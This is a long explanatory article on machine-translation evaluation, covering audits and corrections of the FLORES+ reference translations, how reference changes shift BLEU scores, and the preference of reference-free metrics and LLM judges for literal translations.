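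The first FLORES, from 2019, covered only Nepali and Sinhala. *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark for Low-Resource and Multilingual Machine Translation* (2021) extended it to 101 languages. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on a Meta project that also produced the NLLB models, extended it to about 200. The Open Language Data Initiative (OLDI) now maintains the data as FLORES+. Researchers at universities and companies organise OLDI, which depends on volunteers.

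For FLORES-101, reviewers checked a fifth of each language's translations and required a quality score of 90 out of 100. The 2022 version added automatic checks and independent reviewers, who sent weak translations back. Only 10 languages had to be translated again, compared with 45 for FLORES-101, but mistranslations and unnatural wording were still the most common errors. *No Language Left Behind* explains that many of these languages have little formal writing of this kind, so translators borrow from other languages or translate literally.

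### Translations on both sides

Because all the translations come from the same sentences, researchers can test any pair of languages, such as Hausa and Northern Sotho. Two hundred languages give 39,800 directions, of which only 398 have English on one side. Tests in those 398 directions pair a translation with original text, as the older WMT test sets did. In the other 99%, both the input and the reference are translations.

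A Hausa–Northern Sotho test can therefore have translationese from English on both sides, and no system has to translate a sentence originally written in Hausa. A few newer texts were translated from other languages, such as Tuvan from Russian, but they aren't original texts either.

### An audit of four languages

Taguchi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Languages Still Left Behind*, checked version 2.0 of FLORES+ in Asante Twi, Japanese, Jinghpaw (spoken mainly in northern Myanmar) and South Azerbaijani. For each language, one university-educated native speaker with some translation experience compared the first 50 dev sentences with the English originals. The annotators labelled the type of each error, such as an omission or a misspelling, and rated the faults in each sentence as minor, major or critical. A critical error makes the sentence incomprehensible or loses the essence of the message.

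The FLORES-101 paper does not explain how it calculated its Translation Quality Score (TQS), so Taguchi and colleagues defined their own:

TQS = (3 × correct + 2 × minor + 1 × major + 0 × critical) / (3 × all sentences)

Each term is a number of sentences. The Jinghpaw figures imply 1 correct sentence, 21 with minor errors, 15 with major errors and 13 with critical ones, so the score is (3 + 42 + 15)/150, or 40%. A second score, closer to MQM, subtracts penalties in proportion to the number of words:

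word-based score = 1 − (minor + 5 × major + 10 × critical) / words

| Language | Correct sentences (of 50) | Critical errors | TQS | Word-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 34 | 4 | 76.0 | 83.4 |
| Asante Twi | 27 | 0 | 70.0 | 94.1 |
| South Azerbaijani | 12 | 1 | 64.0 | 85.8 |
| Jinghpaw | 1 | 13 | 40.0 | 70.9 |

No language reaches 90 on the TQS, but that score requires at least 35 of the 50 sentences to be completely correct, even if every fault is minor. The original reviewers may have calculated their score differently, so the table doesn't prove that they misapplied their own standard. Asante Twi passes on the more lenient word-based score, but one of its two scores is probably wrong. Its TQS of 70 implies major errors in 22 of its 23 faulty sentences, and its word-based score of 94 would then require about 37 words per sentence. The same calculation gives 12 to 16 words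 for the other languages.

The kind of error also matters. Most of the errors in South Azerbaijani were misspellings, often a missing invisible character that keeps two letters from joining. Correcting the sentences took 64 word edits for every 100 words but only 16 character edits for every 100 characters. A metric that matches whole words would therefore penalize a correctly spelled output, although a reader would understand both versions. In Jinghpaw, 22 sentences contained mistranslations and 20 omitted something. In one English sentence, the police ask protesters to move back to the pavement because the police have to balance the right to protest with the traffic. In the Jinghpaw reference, people are told to move sideways and to organise the houses that blocked the way.

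Some sentences are hard to translate well. Jinghpaw has no widely accepted word for a tennis "net point" or a "pit stop", and no native word for the season "spring" because the region doesn't have four seasons.

The audit is small compared with WMT's MQM evaluations, in which professionals mark over a thousand sentences. Only one person judged each language, so nobody can calculate agreement between annotators. The English sentences come from 842 articles, about 3.6 from each, so the first 50 may cover only a dozen or so topics. The Jinghpaw result is bad enough to hold despite these limitations, but the Japanese one is less certain.

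### Copied names and natural text

News and travel texts contain many names, which a system can often copy without knowing the target language. To measure how much BLEU rewards this copying, Taguchi and colleagues had GPT-4o pick out the names in each English sentence and used them as the translation. They added the word "dummy" 50 times to avoid the brevity penalty. Across the Latin-script languages, these outputs averaged a BLEU of 0.29.

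Taguchi and colleagues call this score non-trivial, but the scale runs from 0 to 100. If two names match, the output's unigram precision is only 2/52, and a score of 29 would need about 20 matching names per sentence. Because the padding keeps the score close to zero, the experiment shows that matching names raise the score, but not how much they add to a real translation's score. Names can also lower a good system's score. The Hausa reference translated the name of the organisation Planned Parenthood word for word, as "planned parents", so a system that correctly kept the name would lose matches.

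In a second experiment, Taguchi and colleagues fine-tuned two NLLB models on natural Jinghpaw, mainly 38,113 sentences from recorded folktales and accounts of Kachin culture and history. The table gives BLEU for the larger model before and after training on the stories alone. The test stories are other sentences from the same collection, and the test dialogues come from a language textbook.

| Direction | Model | Stories | Dialogues | FLORES+ |
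|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Jinghpaw | as released | 4.15 | 16.95 | 10.97 |
| English–Jinghpaw | trained on stories | 12.19 | 24.41 | 2.26 |
| Jinghpaw–English | as released | 2.29 | 16.66 | 13.95 |
| Jinghpaw–English | trained on stories | 12.95 | 18.09 | 5.48 |

A developer who used only FLORES+ would reject the training, although it improved the translation of stories and dialogues. Bad references may explain part of the drop in scores for translation into Jinghpaw, where the annotator had found one correct sentence in 50. They can't explain the drop for translation into English, where the reference is the original English text, though the faulty Jinghpaw is then the input. The simplest explanation is the subject matter, since a model trained on folktales will probably get worse at translating news. Nobody rated the outputs, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of bad references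 from the effect of subject matter.

### Corrections for four African languages

*Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages* (2022) reports that a linguist found misspellings, unadapted loanwords and wrong tone marks in the Yorùbá part of FLORES-101. In *Correcting FLORES Evaluation Dataset for Four African Languages*, Abdulmumin, Mkhwanazi and colleagues (2024) corrected the references. Native-speaker volunteers, mostly students and researchers in computing and linguistics, compared each translation with the English and fixed the errors.

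The Hausa references were the worst. Many sentences were incoherent, and several wrong word choices matched Google Translate's, so Abdulmumin and colleagues suspected machine translation. Few sentences matched Google's output exactly, but its system may have changed since the references were made. If the references were machine-translated, they favour Google Translate and similar systems, as the post-edited Czech reference of 2020 favoured ONLINE-B.

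The other languages had fewer faults, and most were smaller. The isiZulu references used three different words for January. One Northern Sotho sentence about a Caesarean section described Nadia as both the baby and the patient. The Xitsonga references used an isiZulu word for "President."

To measure the changes, Abdulmumin and colleagues calculated the token divergence between the old and the corrected text:

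divergence = (words only in the old text + words only in the new text) / all different words in either text

If a sentence has 20 different words and a corrector replaces 3, the divergence is 6/23, or 26%. The figures in the table cover only the sentences that the volunteers changed.

| Language | Sentences corrected, dev | Sentences corrected, devtest | Divergence, dev | Divergence, devtest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
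| Hausa | 63.4% | 6.9% | 24.7% | 49.2% |
| Northern Sotho | 6.7% | 6.1% | 28.9% | 28.0% |
| Xitsonga | – | 8.2% | – | 27.4% |
| isiZulu | 19.1% | 22.3% | 23.7% | 31.8% |

The volunteers changed fewer Hausa sentences in devtest than in the other part, but they changed those sentences about twice as much. This suggests that they repaired only the worst translations in devtest, since its translations were unlikely to be nine times better. Researchers usually report results on devtest, so many Hausa errors may still affect published scores.

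Abdulmumin and colleagues report BLEU figures, such as 56.6 for the changed Hausa devtest sentences, that compare the old references with the corrected ones. They did not score any translation system with the corrected references.

### How corrections move system scores

Two later studies did rescore systems. For *Correcting the Tamazight Portions of FLORES+ and OLDI Seed Datasets* (Öktem, Farhi and colleagues, 2025), two linguists revised the references in Standard Moroccan Tamazight, changing 36% of the sentences, with an average divergence of 19%. Seven existing systems, from NLLB models to Claude and Gemini, then gained between 0.03 and 0.18 BLEU points for translation into Tamazight, and their ranking stayed the same apart from a tie. The gains are tiny, probably because the systems' translations shared so few words with either version of the references. None of the systems reached a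 BLEU of 8.

The effect was very large in Norwegian Bokmål, the more common of the two written forms of Norwegian. *Improved Norwegian Bokmål Translations for FLORES* (Mæhlum, Evensen and Scherrer, 2025) describes three versions of the translation. The original translated the metal iron as a clothes iron. After Mæhlum and colleagues complained, version 2.0 of FLORES+ replaced every sentence in November 2024, but the new text had errors of its own. It turned a bill before a legislature, which the original had translated correctly, into an invoice, and an engraver into a digger. Mæhlum and colleagues then corrected 64% of the devtest sentences and 71% of the dev sentences, with two annotators each working about 25 hours. The table shows BLEU for three systems translating the English dev sentences.

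| Reference | MADLAD | NLLB | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original version | 33.4 | 31.3 | 34.9 |
| Version 2.0 | 62.1 | 59.0 | 69.5 |
| Corrected by Mæhlum and colleagues | 56.1 | 52.0 | 60.1 |

The system outputs are the same in every row. All three references rank the systems in the same order, but OPUS-MT's lead over NLLB grows from 3.6 points to 10.5 with version 2.0. Mæhlum and colleagues suspect that version 2.0 contains more translationese, since the original followed English sentence structure less closely. For example, all three systems wrote *elementer* for chemical elements, where the corrected reference has the correct Norwegian term, *grunnstoffer*.

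Scores near 70 are also unusually high for a single human reference. The best English–German system of 2019 reached about 45. The high scores would be explained if version 2.0 was drafted by machine translation. Mæhlum and colleagues doubt that professionals made all the translations, but they did not test for machine translation. Their own version keeps most of the version 2.0 text, so it may have inherited some of the same bias.

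They also translated the Norwegian texts into English. OPUS-MT scored 44.1 BLEU on the original Norwegian, 66.7 on version 2.0 and 58.4 on the corrected text. More literal Norwegian therefore raises scores both as a reference and as an input. In a test between two translated languages, the two effects could add up.

### Submitting corrections and comparing versions

OLDI treats the references as unfinished. In *Findings of the WMT 2025 Shared Task*, Dale, Burchell and colleagues (2025) conclude from the Norwegian and Tamazight revisions that such datasets need continuous improvement, with speakers directly involved. They also see the dependence on English as a barrier for communities whose second language is not English. BOUQuET, a newer test set, lets translators work from any of nine source languages, including Hindi and Spanish.

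Under OLDI's *Contribution Guidelines*, a speaker who wants to correct a translation first contacts the organisers to avoid duplicating work. The contributor then provides the exact language code and a dataset card, which records the language variety and how the translators worked. The translators must accept a common set of rules, and the contributor submits the new files through Hugging Face, the website that hosts the data. WMT also invites corrections each year, along with a short paper. The WMT26 call generally forbids contributors to FLORES+ from even consulting machine translation, but allows post-edited text in exceptional cases agreed with the organisers in advance.

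OLDI accepted the corrections for the four African languages and Asturian in 2024, and those for Norwegian Bokmål and Tamazight in 2025. OLDI's *Dataset card for Standard Moroccan Tamazight* places the Tamazight revision in version 4.0. OLDI's *Papers* list, which runs to 2025, includes no correction for the four languages that Taguchi and colleagues audited.

No formula converts scores from one version to another. If a researcher compared a new Norwegian result on version 2.0 with an older published one, an identical system could appear to gain 28 to 35 BLEU points. The safe method is to score every system's output against the same version and name that version, as Taguchi and colleagues do. Öktem and colleagues print the old and new scores side by side. Rescoring older results requires finding the saved outputs or running the system again, which Mæhlum and colleagues urge earlier users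 of the Norwegian data to do. OLDI's changelog lists what changed, though its note on the Norwegian update mentions only a quality assessment.

Corrections also don't automatically reach datasets built from the references. Belebele, a reading test in 122 language variants, uses the FLORES-200 translations, including the faulty Norwegian ones. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests translation metrics by inserting up to five errors into FLORES+ references, including Japanese ones, and assumes that the original references were correct. If Taguchi and colleagues' sample is typical, about a third of the Japanese references already contained an error.

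## Scoring without a reference, and the preference for literal output

Scoring translations without a reference avoids errors caused by bad references, as well as the slow work of correcting them in each language. For Chinese–English in 2023, GPT-4's scores without a reference agreed with human judgments far better than BLEU's did. But faults that don't come from the reference remain, and many reference-free metrics still favour literal translations.

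### What a judge does

Trained QE metrics such as CometKiwi learn from human ratings, but a language model used as a judge needs only a prompt. Depending on the prompt, the model gives either a score from 0 to 100 or a list of errors, which a program converts into penalty points as in MQM.

Lavie and colleagues illustrate the task with the Italian sentence *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian") and the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!". A prompt for an error-marking judge could read: "List the errors in this English translation of the Italian sentence. Copy the affected words and give each error's type and severity." A good judge would return something like the first three columns of this invented example. The last column shows the MQM penalties.

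| Marked words | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | mistranslation of "we" | major | 5 |
| Spanish | mistranslation of "Italian" | major | 5 |
| ! | punctuation | minor | 0.1 |

The total is 10.1 points. A user can check each mark, which is impossible with a bare score, but the marks are less reliable than a person's. In the error-marking part of the WMT 2025 evaluation task, every team used a language model, and the models still had trouble locating the exact words in error and judging how serious each error was.

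For a table description, the judge receives the table instead of a source sentence and marks whatever the table does not support. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, evaluated systems this way without references. They collected new data from public sources so that the models could not have seen the test items. Both people and GPT-4 then marked errors in texts by three open models from 2023, and both found at least one error of meaning in more than 80% of the texts.

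Newer judges are useful but far from exact, as *FreshTab* and Efimov-Zhang and colleagues' audit showed. A judge, like a model that writes the text, can also have memorised Wikipedia. Given Michael Dahlquist's infobox and a sentence that puts him in the band Silkworm, a judge should mark the band as unsupported, but one that learned the fact in training may accept it. Kochelka and colleagues' comparison suggests that such knowledge affects some judges more than others.

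### What the reference added at WMT 2025

The WMT 2025 evaluation task compared 48 metrics and judges, some with a reference and some without. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs with references. The system-level figure measures how well a metric agrees with people about which of two systems is better, taking into account how certain each result is. For the segment-level figure, two translations of the same text are compared, and the figure is the share of these pairs for which the metric and people agree on which is better or that they are equal. TASER is a set of instructions for OpenAI's reasoning model o3.

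| Metric | Uses the reference | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | yes | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET (2022) | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| CometKiwi (2022) | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| MetricX-25 | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25 | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| TASER | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| TASER | no | 0.833 | 0.499 |
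| GPT-4.1 | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |

GPT-4.1 ranked whole systems better than any word-matching metric but did worse than BLEU on single segments. The two TASER rows best show the effect of the reference, because the same model did the scoring in both. Adding the reference barely changed the model's ranking of systems but raised its segment-level accuracy by five percentage points.

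Ties probably explain part of the judges' poor segment-level result. The organisers included a baseline that reads only the source, so it gives every translation of a sentence the same score. Its accuracy was 0.193, because it is right only when people also rated two translations equal. A metric that guessed at random and never gave ties would be right on half of the remaining comparisons, or about 40% of the total. Claude 4 did worse, at 0.352, most likely because it gave many different translations the same score. Such ties matter little once a system's scores are averaged over hundreds of segments.

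A second baseline scores the output without using the source or a reference. Its segment-level accuracy was 0.494, slightly higher than GPT-4.1's. Some of metrics' segment-level accuracy therefore has nothing to do with whether the translation matches the source.

The trained metrics also did unusually badly because several translation teams had tuned their systems on automatic metrics, which gave those systems higher scores than they deserved. When Lavie and colleagues removed the systems that had probably been tuned this way, COMET's system-level figure rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while the figures for BLEU and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. Word-matching metrics have a small advantage here because few developers still train systems to raise their BLEU scores.

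The organisers also compared five language pairs in which the human reference ranked first with three in which it ranked around tenth. Between the first group and the second, the system-level figure fell by 0.163 for YiSi-1 and 0.151 for BLEU, but by only 0.043 for COMET. Some small language models that score without a reference improved by about 0.2, which the references can't have caused because these models don't use them. The three pairs with poor references translate into Russian, Chinese and German, which small models handle much better than Estonian or Icelandic. Differences between the languages could also account for some of the drops for YiSi-1, BLEU and COMET, so the comparison is only rough evidence of how much a bad reference lowers a metric's figure.

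### Combining both kinds

The organisers of the WMT25 translation task combined metrics that use a reference with metrics that do not. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* explains that metrics with a reference usually agree better with human judgements when the reference is good, while those without one are safer when it is not. The ranking averages five scores. MetricX-24 and XCOMET use the reference, while CometKiwi and two language-model judges, GPT-4.1 and Command A, do not.

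The five use different scales, so the organisers first converted each system's score x on each metric to

z = (x − median) / (highest score − 25th percentile)

The median and percentile are taken over all systems. Because the denominator excludes the lowest quarter, one broken system can't shrink the differences between the others. The organisers then averaged the five z values with equal weight and rescaled the result so that the best system has rank 1 and the worst has a rank equal to the number of systems.

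Averaging helps less when several metrics share a fault. For English–Egyptian Arabic, Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the averaged ranking and Gemini 2.5 Pro came eighth. All three trained metrics scored Shy-hunyuan-MT higher (XCOMET gave it 0.388 and Gemini 0.267), while both LLM judges scored Gemini higher (GPT-4.1 gave it 84.5 and Shy-hunyuan-MT 75.0). Human raters later placed Gemini first for most language pairs, so the judges may well have been more accurate. The organisers warn that learned metrics often agree with one another and that some teams had used the judges' prompt to train their systems.

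As an exception, the ranking for Bhojpuri and Maasai used only a version of chrF, computed against the human references, because nobody had established how reliable the learned metrics and judges are for these languages.

### Idioms translated word for word

Idioms show a literal bias most clearly, because a word-for-word translation is usually wrong. Marmonier, Sagot and Bawden (2026), in *The Lay of the Land in Idiom-Translation Quality Estimation*, wrote 163 sets across nine languages, each with an English sentence, a literal translation and an idiomatic one. For "That name doesn't ring a bell", the literal Spanish is *Ese nombre no toca una campana*, which is about touching an actual bell. The idiomatic version, *Ese nombre no me suena*, means the name isn't familiar.

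They joined these sentences at random into segments of two to five, which gave 10,963 items. Eleven trained metrics and ten open-weight language models scored both versions without a reference. The language models were prompted to give a score from 0 ("no meaning preserved") to 100. For each metric and language, the researchers divided the average score of the literal versions by that of the idiomatic ones, so a ratio above 1 means that the literal versions scored higher. MetricX counts errors, so they inverted its ratio.

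| Metric or judge | Parameters (billions) | Languages with a ratio above 1 | French | Greek | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi (2022) | 0.6 | 9 of 9 | 1.22 | 1.45 | 1.07 |
| XCOMET-XL | 3.5 | 8 of 9 | 1.50 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 10.5 | 2 of 9 | 0.97 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| MetricX-23 XXL | 13 | 8 of 9 | 1.40 | 1.32 | 0.88 |
| MetricX-24 Large | 1.2 | 7 of 9 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 0.98 |
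| MetricX-24 XXL | 13 | 0 of 9 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 32 | 7 of 9 | 1.07 | 1.60 | 0.73 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 | 0 of 9 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.28 |

Gemma 4 31B and the two larger versions of MetricX-24 were the only systems of the 21 that scored the idiomatic versions higher in every language. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones of the same family, but OLMo 3, which is about as large as Gemma 4 31B, still favoured the literal versions in seven languages. Marmonier and colleagues attribute this to its training on far fewer languages. The smallest Qwen 3 model had ratios close to 1 because it gave nearly everything the same score.

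Letting a model reason before answering did not reliably help. With reasoning, the smallest Gemma model's ratio for Greek rose from 2.12 to 3.24, while the largest model's fell from 0.58 to 0.49.

Another test used segments of three sentences in which none, one, two or all three were literal. A metric that scores these four versions in the right order has a Kendall's tau of 1. Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning, had an average tau ranging from 0.72 for Greek to 0.999 for Turkish. MetricX-24 XXL ranged from 0.36 for Arabic to 0.96 for Russian, so it often failed to order the mixed versions correctly. The 2022 CometKiwi had a negative tau for all nine languages.

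These results matter for WMT's preliminary ranking because two of its metrics, XCOMET-XL and the corresponding version of CometKiwi, favoured the literal versions in eight of the nine languages. XCOMET uses a reference in that ranking, though, which may reduce its bias. The findings of WMT's 2026 evaluation task, listed in Machine Translate's *WMT26*, are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators", but most of the small open models in this test were not competitive on idioms.

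The test is narrower than one would expect from 10,963 items, because seven of the languages have only 15 original sentences each. Joining these sentences at random also produces segments that make no sense as a whole. In addition, some of the literal versions are good translations. *Il a couru aussi vite qu'il le pouvait* is ordinary French for "He ran as fast as he could", so it is not an error for a metric to score it above *Il a couru à toute vitesse* ("He ran at full speed"). Such cases are too few to explain ratios of 1.5 or 2.

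### Slang, poems and other free translation

*Beyond Literal Mapping* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of texts that resist literal translation. Its dataset, MENT, includes social media posts, culture-specific expressions, poetry and literature, between Chinese and English in both directions. Ten systems translated each text, and at least two annotators with translation degrees rated every translation on a five-point scale, giving 7,530 scores. The researchers chose overall ratings over MQM because a misunderstood piece of slang can spoil a whole sentence, which makes it hard to say which words are wrong.

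The researchers found that traditional metrics often gave high scores to literal but wrong translations and low scores to idiomatic ones. Language models generally did better as judges, but their scores were inconsistent and they lacked information about recent slang. The researchers' method, RATE, lets a judge search the web for unknown expressions and compare a translation's score with those of other translations. It improved combined agreement with people at the system and segment levels by at least 3.2 points.

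Tian and colleagues' favourable result for judges is consistent with the idiom test, where the literal bias was weakest for Chinese. All the larger Qwen and Gemma models had ratios below 1 for Chinese, while several were above 1 for Greek. Evidence from Chinese and English alone would therefore make judges look safer than they are for many other languages.

MENT's comparison of metrics with and without references also needs care. For most texts, Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote five translations, and annotators picked the best one and edited it if necessary. They edited only 29% of the references, so most are machine output that a person approved. Gemini 2.5 Pro is one of the ten systems scored, and if the two models write alike, its translations will match these references unusually well.

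### Which translation a model finds more probable

Kunz and colleagues' 2026 English–Swedish dataset tests language models without asking them for a score. It contains 600 sentences from film and television subtitles, each with Swedish translations by OPUS-MT (a small translation system) and GPT-5, and an alternative by a native speaker. The annotators picked sentences in which OPUS-MT's version showed translationese. For example, OPUS-MT translated "Poor little thing", said to comfort someone, as *Stackars lilla sak*, but in Swedish *sak* refers only to objects. A Swede would say *Din stackare*, roughly "you poor thing".

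The researchers measured which version gets a higher probability from each of 16 models with up to 12 billion parameters. Adding words lowers a sentence's probability, so the researchers averaged the log probability over the words, as Prism does. They scored the Swedish once alone and once after an instruction to translate the English sentence.

With the Swedish alone, the models gave the human version the higher probability in 46% to 58% of cases, which is close to chance. With the English sentence in the prompt, the share fell to between 32% and 49%. The effect was strongest for sentences that the annotators had labelled direct translations. Three of the better models preferred OPUS-MT's version of these in 37% to 45% of cases without the English, and in 54% to 71% with the English and ten preceding sentences. Preceding sentences helped somewhat on the whole dataset, where the best model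 chose the human version 49% of the time with only the sentence to translate and 57% with five preceding sentences as well.

The comparison with GPT-5 is harder to interpret. Models chose the human translation even less often, but the second annotator judged GPT-5's translation as good as the human one in about 40% of cases and better in 6%, so preferring GPT-5's is often reasonable.

A model's probabilities differ from the score it would give as a judge, but some metrics use them directly. One entry at WMT 2025, UvA-MT, scored translations by their average probability under an adapted version of Gemma 3 12B, one of the models in the Swedish test. Its system-level figure was 0.466, lower than the baseline that reads only the source. A preference for literal text may have contributed, but the entry could have done poorly for other reasons.

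### Literal drafts and how people and models revise them

Translation scholars have long suspected that people also start with a literal translation and move away from the source as they revise. This is called the deliteralization hypothesis. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) tests it on WMT24++, which has professional translations of 960 English segments into 54 languages and regional varieties, and a post-edited version of each translation.

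They measured literality with an index that combines six measures, such as how many words line up one to one with the source, how similar the grammar is and how close the sentence vectors are. Each measure is scaled from 0 to 1 within a language pair, and the index is a weighted average:

literality = Σ (weight × scaled measure)

Each measure's weight in the index depends on how often it picked out the literal version in the idiom sentences that the researchers later used to test metrics. Human translations averaged 0.582 on this index and their post-edited versions 0.576, compared with 0.619 for NLLB's smaller model, about 0.61 for Qwen 3 32B and 0.594 for Gemma 4 31B. Machine translation is still more literal than human translation, although the best of these models come close.

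When the researchers asked the models to keep improving their own translations, the translations became less literal with almost every version. By the fifth version, Gemma 4 31B's literality score was 0.525, well below that of the human translators. The model's average MetricX-24 score, where lower is better, was 3.50 for the first version and 4.10 for the fifth. The models produced a fifth version for less than a quarter of the segments, so the two averages cover different texts, but they are no evidence that ever freer translations are better.

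Human post-editors left about half of the draft segments unchanged, and the ones they changed tended to be slightly more literal than the rest. Language models rewrote 87% to 99% of the segments, and the few they left unchanged tended to be more literal. Both tendencies are weak. The correlation between a draft's literality and the chance of a change was 0.03 for people and between −0.07 and −0.10 for the models, so literality explains at most about 1% of the variation in these decisions. But the correlation was negative for every model, which fits the results on idioms and Swedish subtitles. When the models rewrote a draft, they usually made it less literal, except for one of the OLMo models.

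### Why the literal bias survives

Reference-free metrics probably prefer literal output partly because they compare it with the source. One of the six measures in the literality index is the similarity between the source and translation vectors from LaBSE, a model built to recognise sentences with the same meaning in different languages. In the idiom data, LaBSE gave the literal version the higher similarity in about 99% of cases, even though most of those versions are wrong. A reference-free metric has little besides the source to compare a translation with, so it must learn when closeness to the source is misleading. A good reference containing *no me suena* would give it a direct hint.

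The Swedish experiment is the most direct test of this explanation, because adding the English sentence was enough to push all 16 models towards the literal version. However, it concerns probabilities, and nobody can run the same test on a QE metric, which needs the source as input.

Training text is another likely cause. Kunz and colleagues cite research showing that much of the web text in smaller languages is translated, so a model learns translated phrasing as normal usage. They compared Meta's Llama 3 8B with a version that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text. The further training raised the share of human versions preferred from 48% to 57% when the English was left out, but only from 41% to 43% when the English was included without the preceding sentences.

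Metrics trained on human ratings may also learn a bias towards literal translation. Freitag and colleagues' English–German results suggest that crowd workers mark free translations down more than professionals do, perhaps because literal ones are easier to check. None of these studies trained the same metric on each group's ratings to see whether the bias carries over.

The closest thing to such a test is the change from MetricX-23 to MetricX-24. For French, the largest version's ratio fell from 1.40 to 0.76 with no change in size. MetricX-24 was trained on more MQM ratings by professionals, but it was also trained on artificial examples of bad translations and on scoring both with and without references, so the additional ratings may not have caused the drop.

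The bias can also spread from metrics to the systems they score. Developers use QE metrics to filter training data, choose among a system's candidate translations, and reward systems during training. A system trained with a metric that scores *no toca una campana* above *no me suena* would learn to write the literal phrase.
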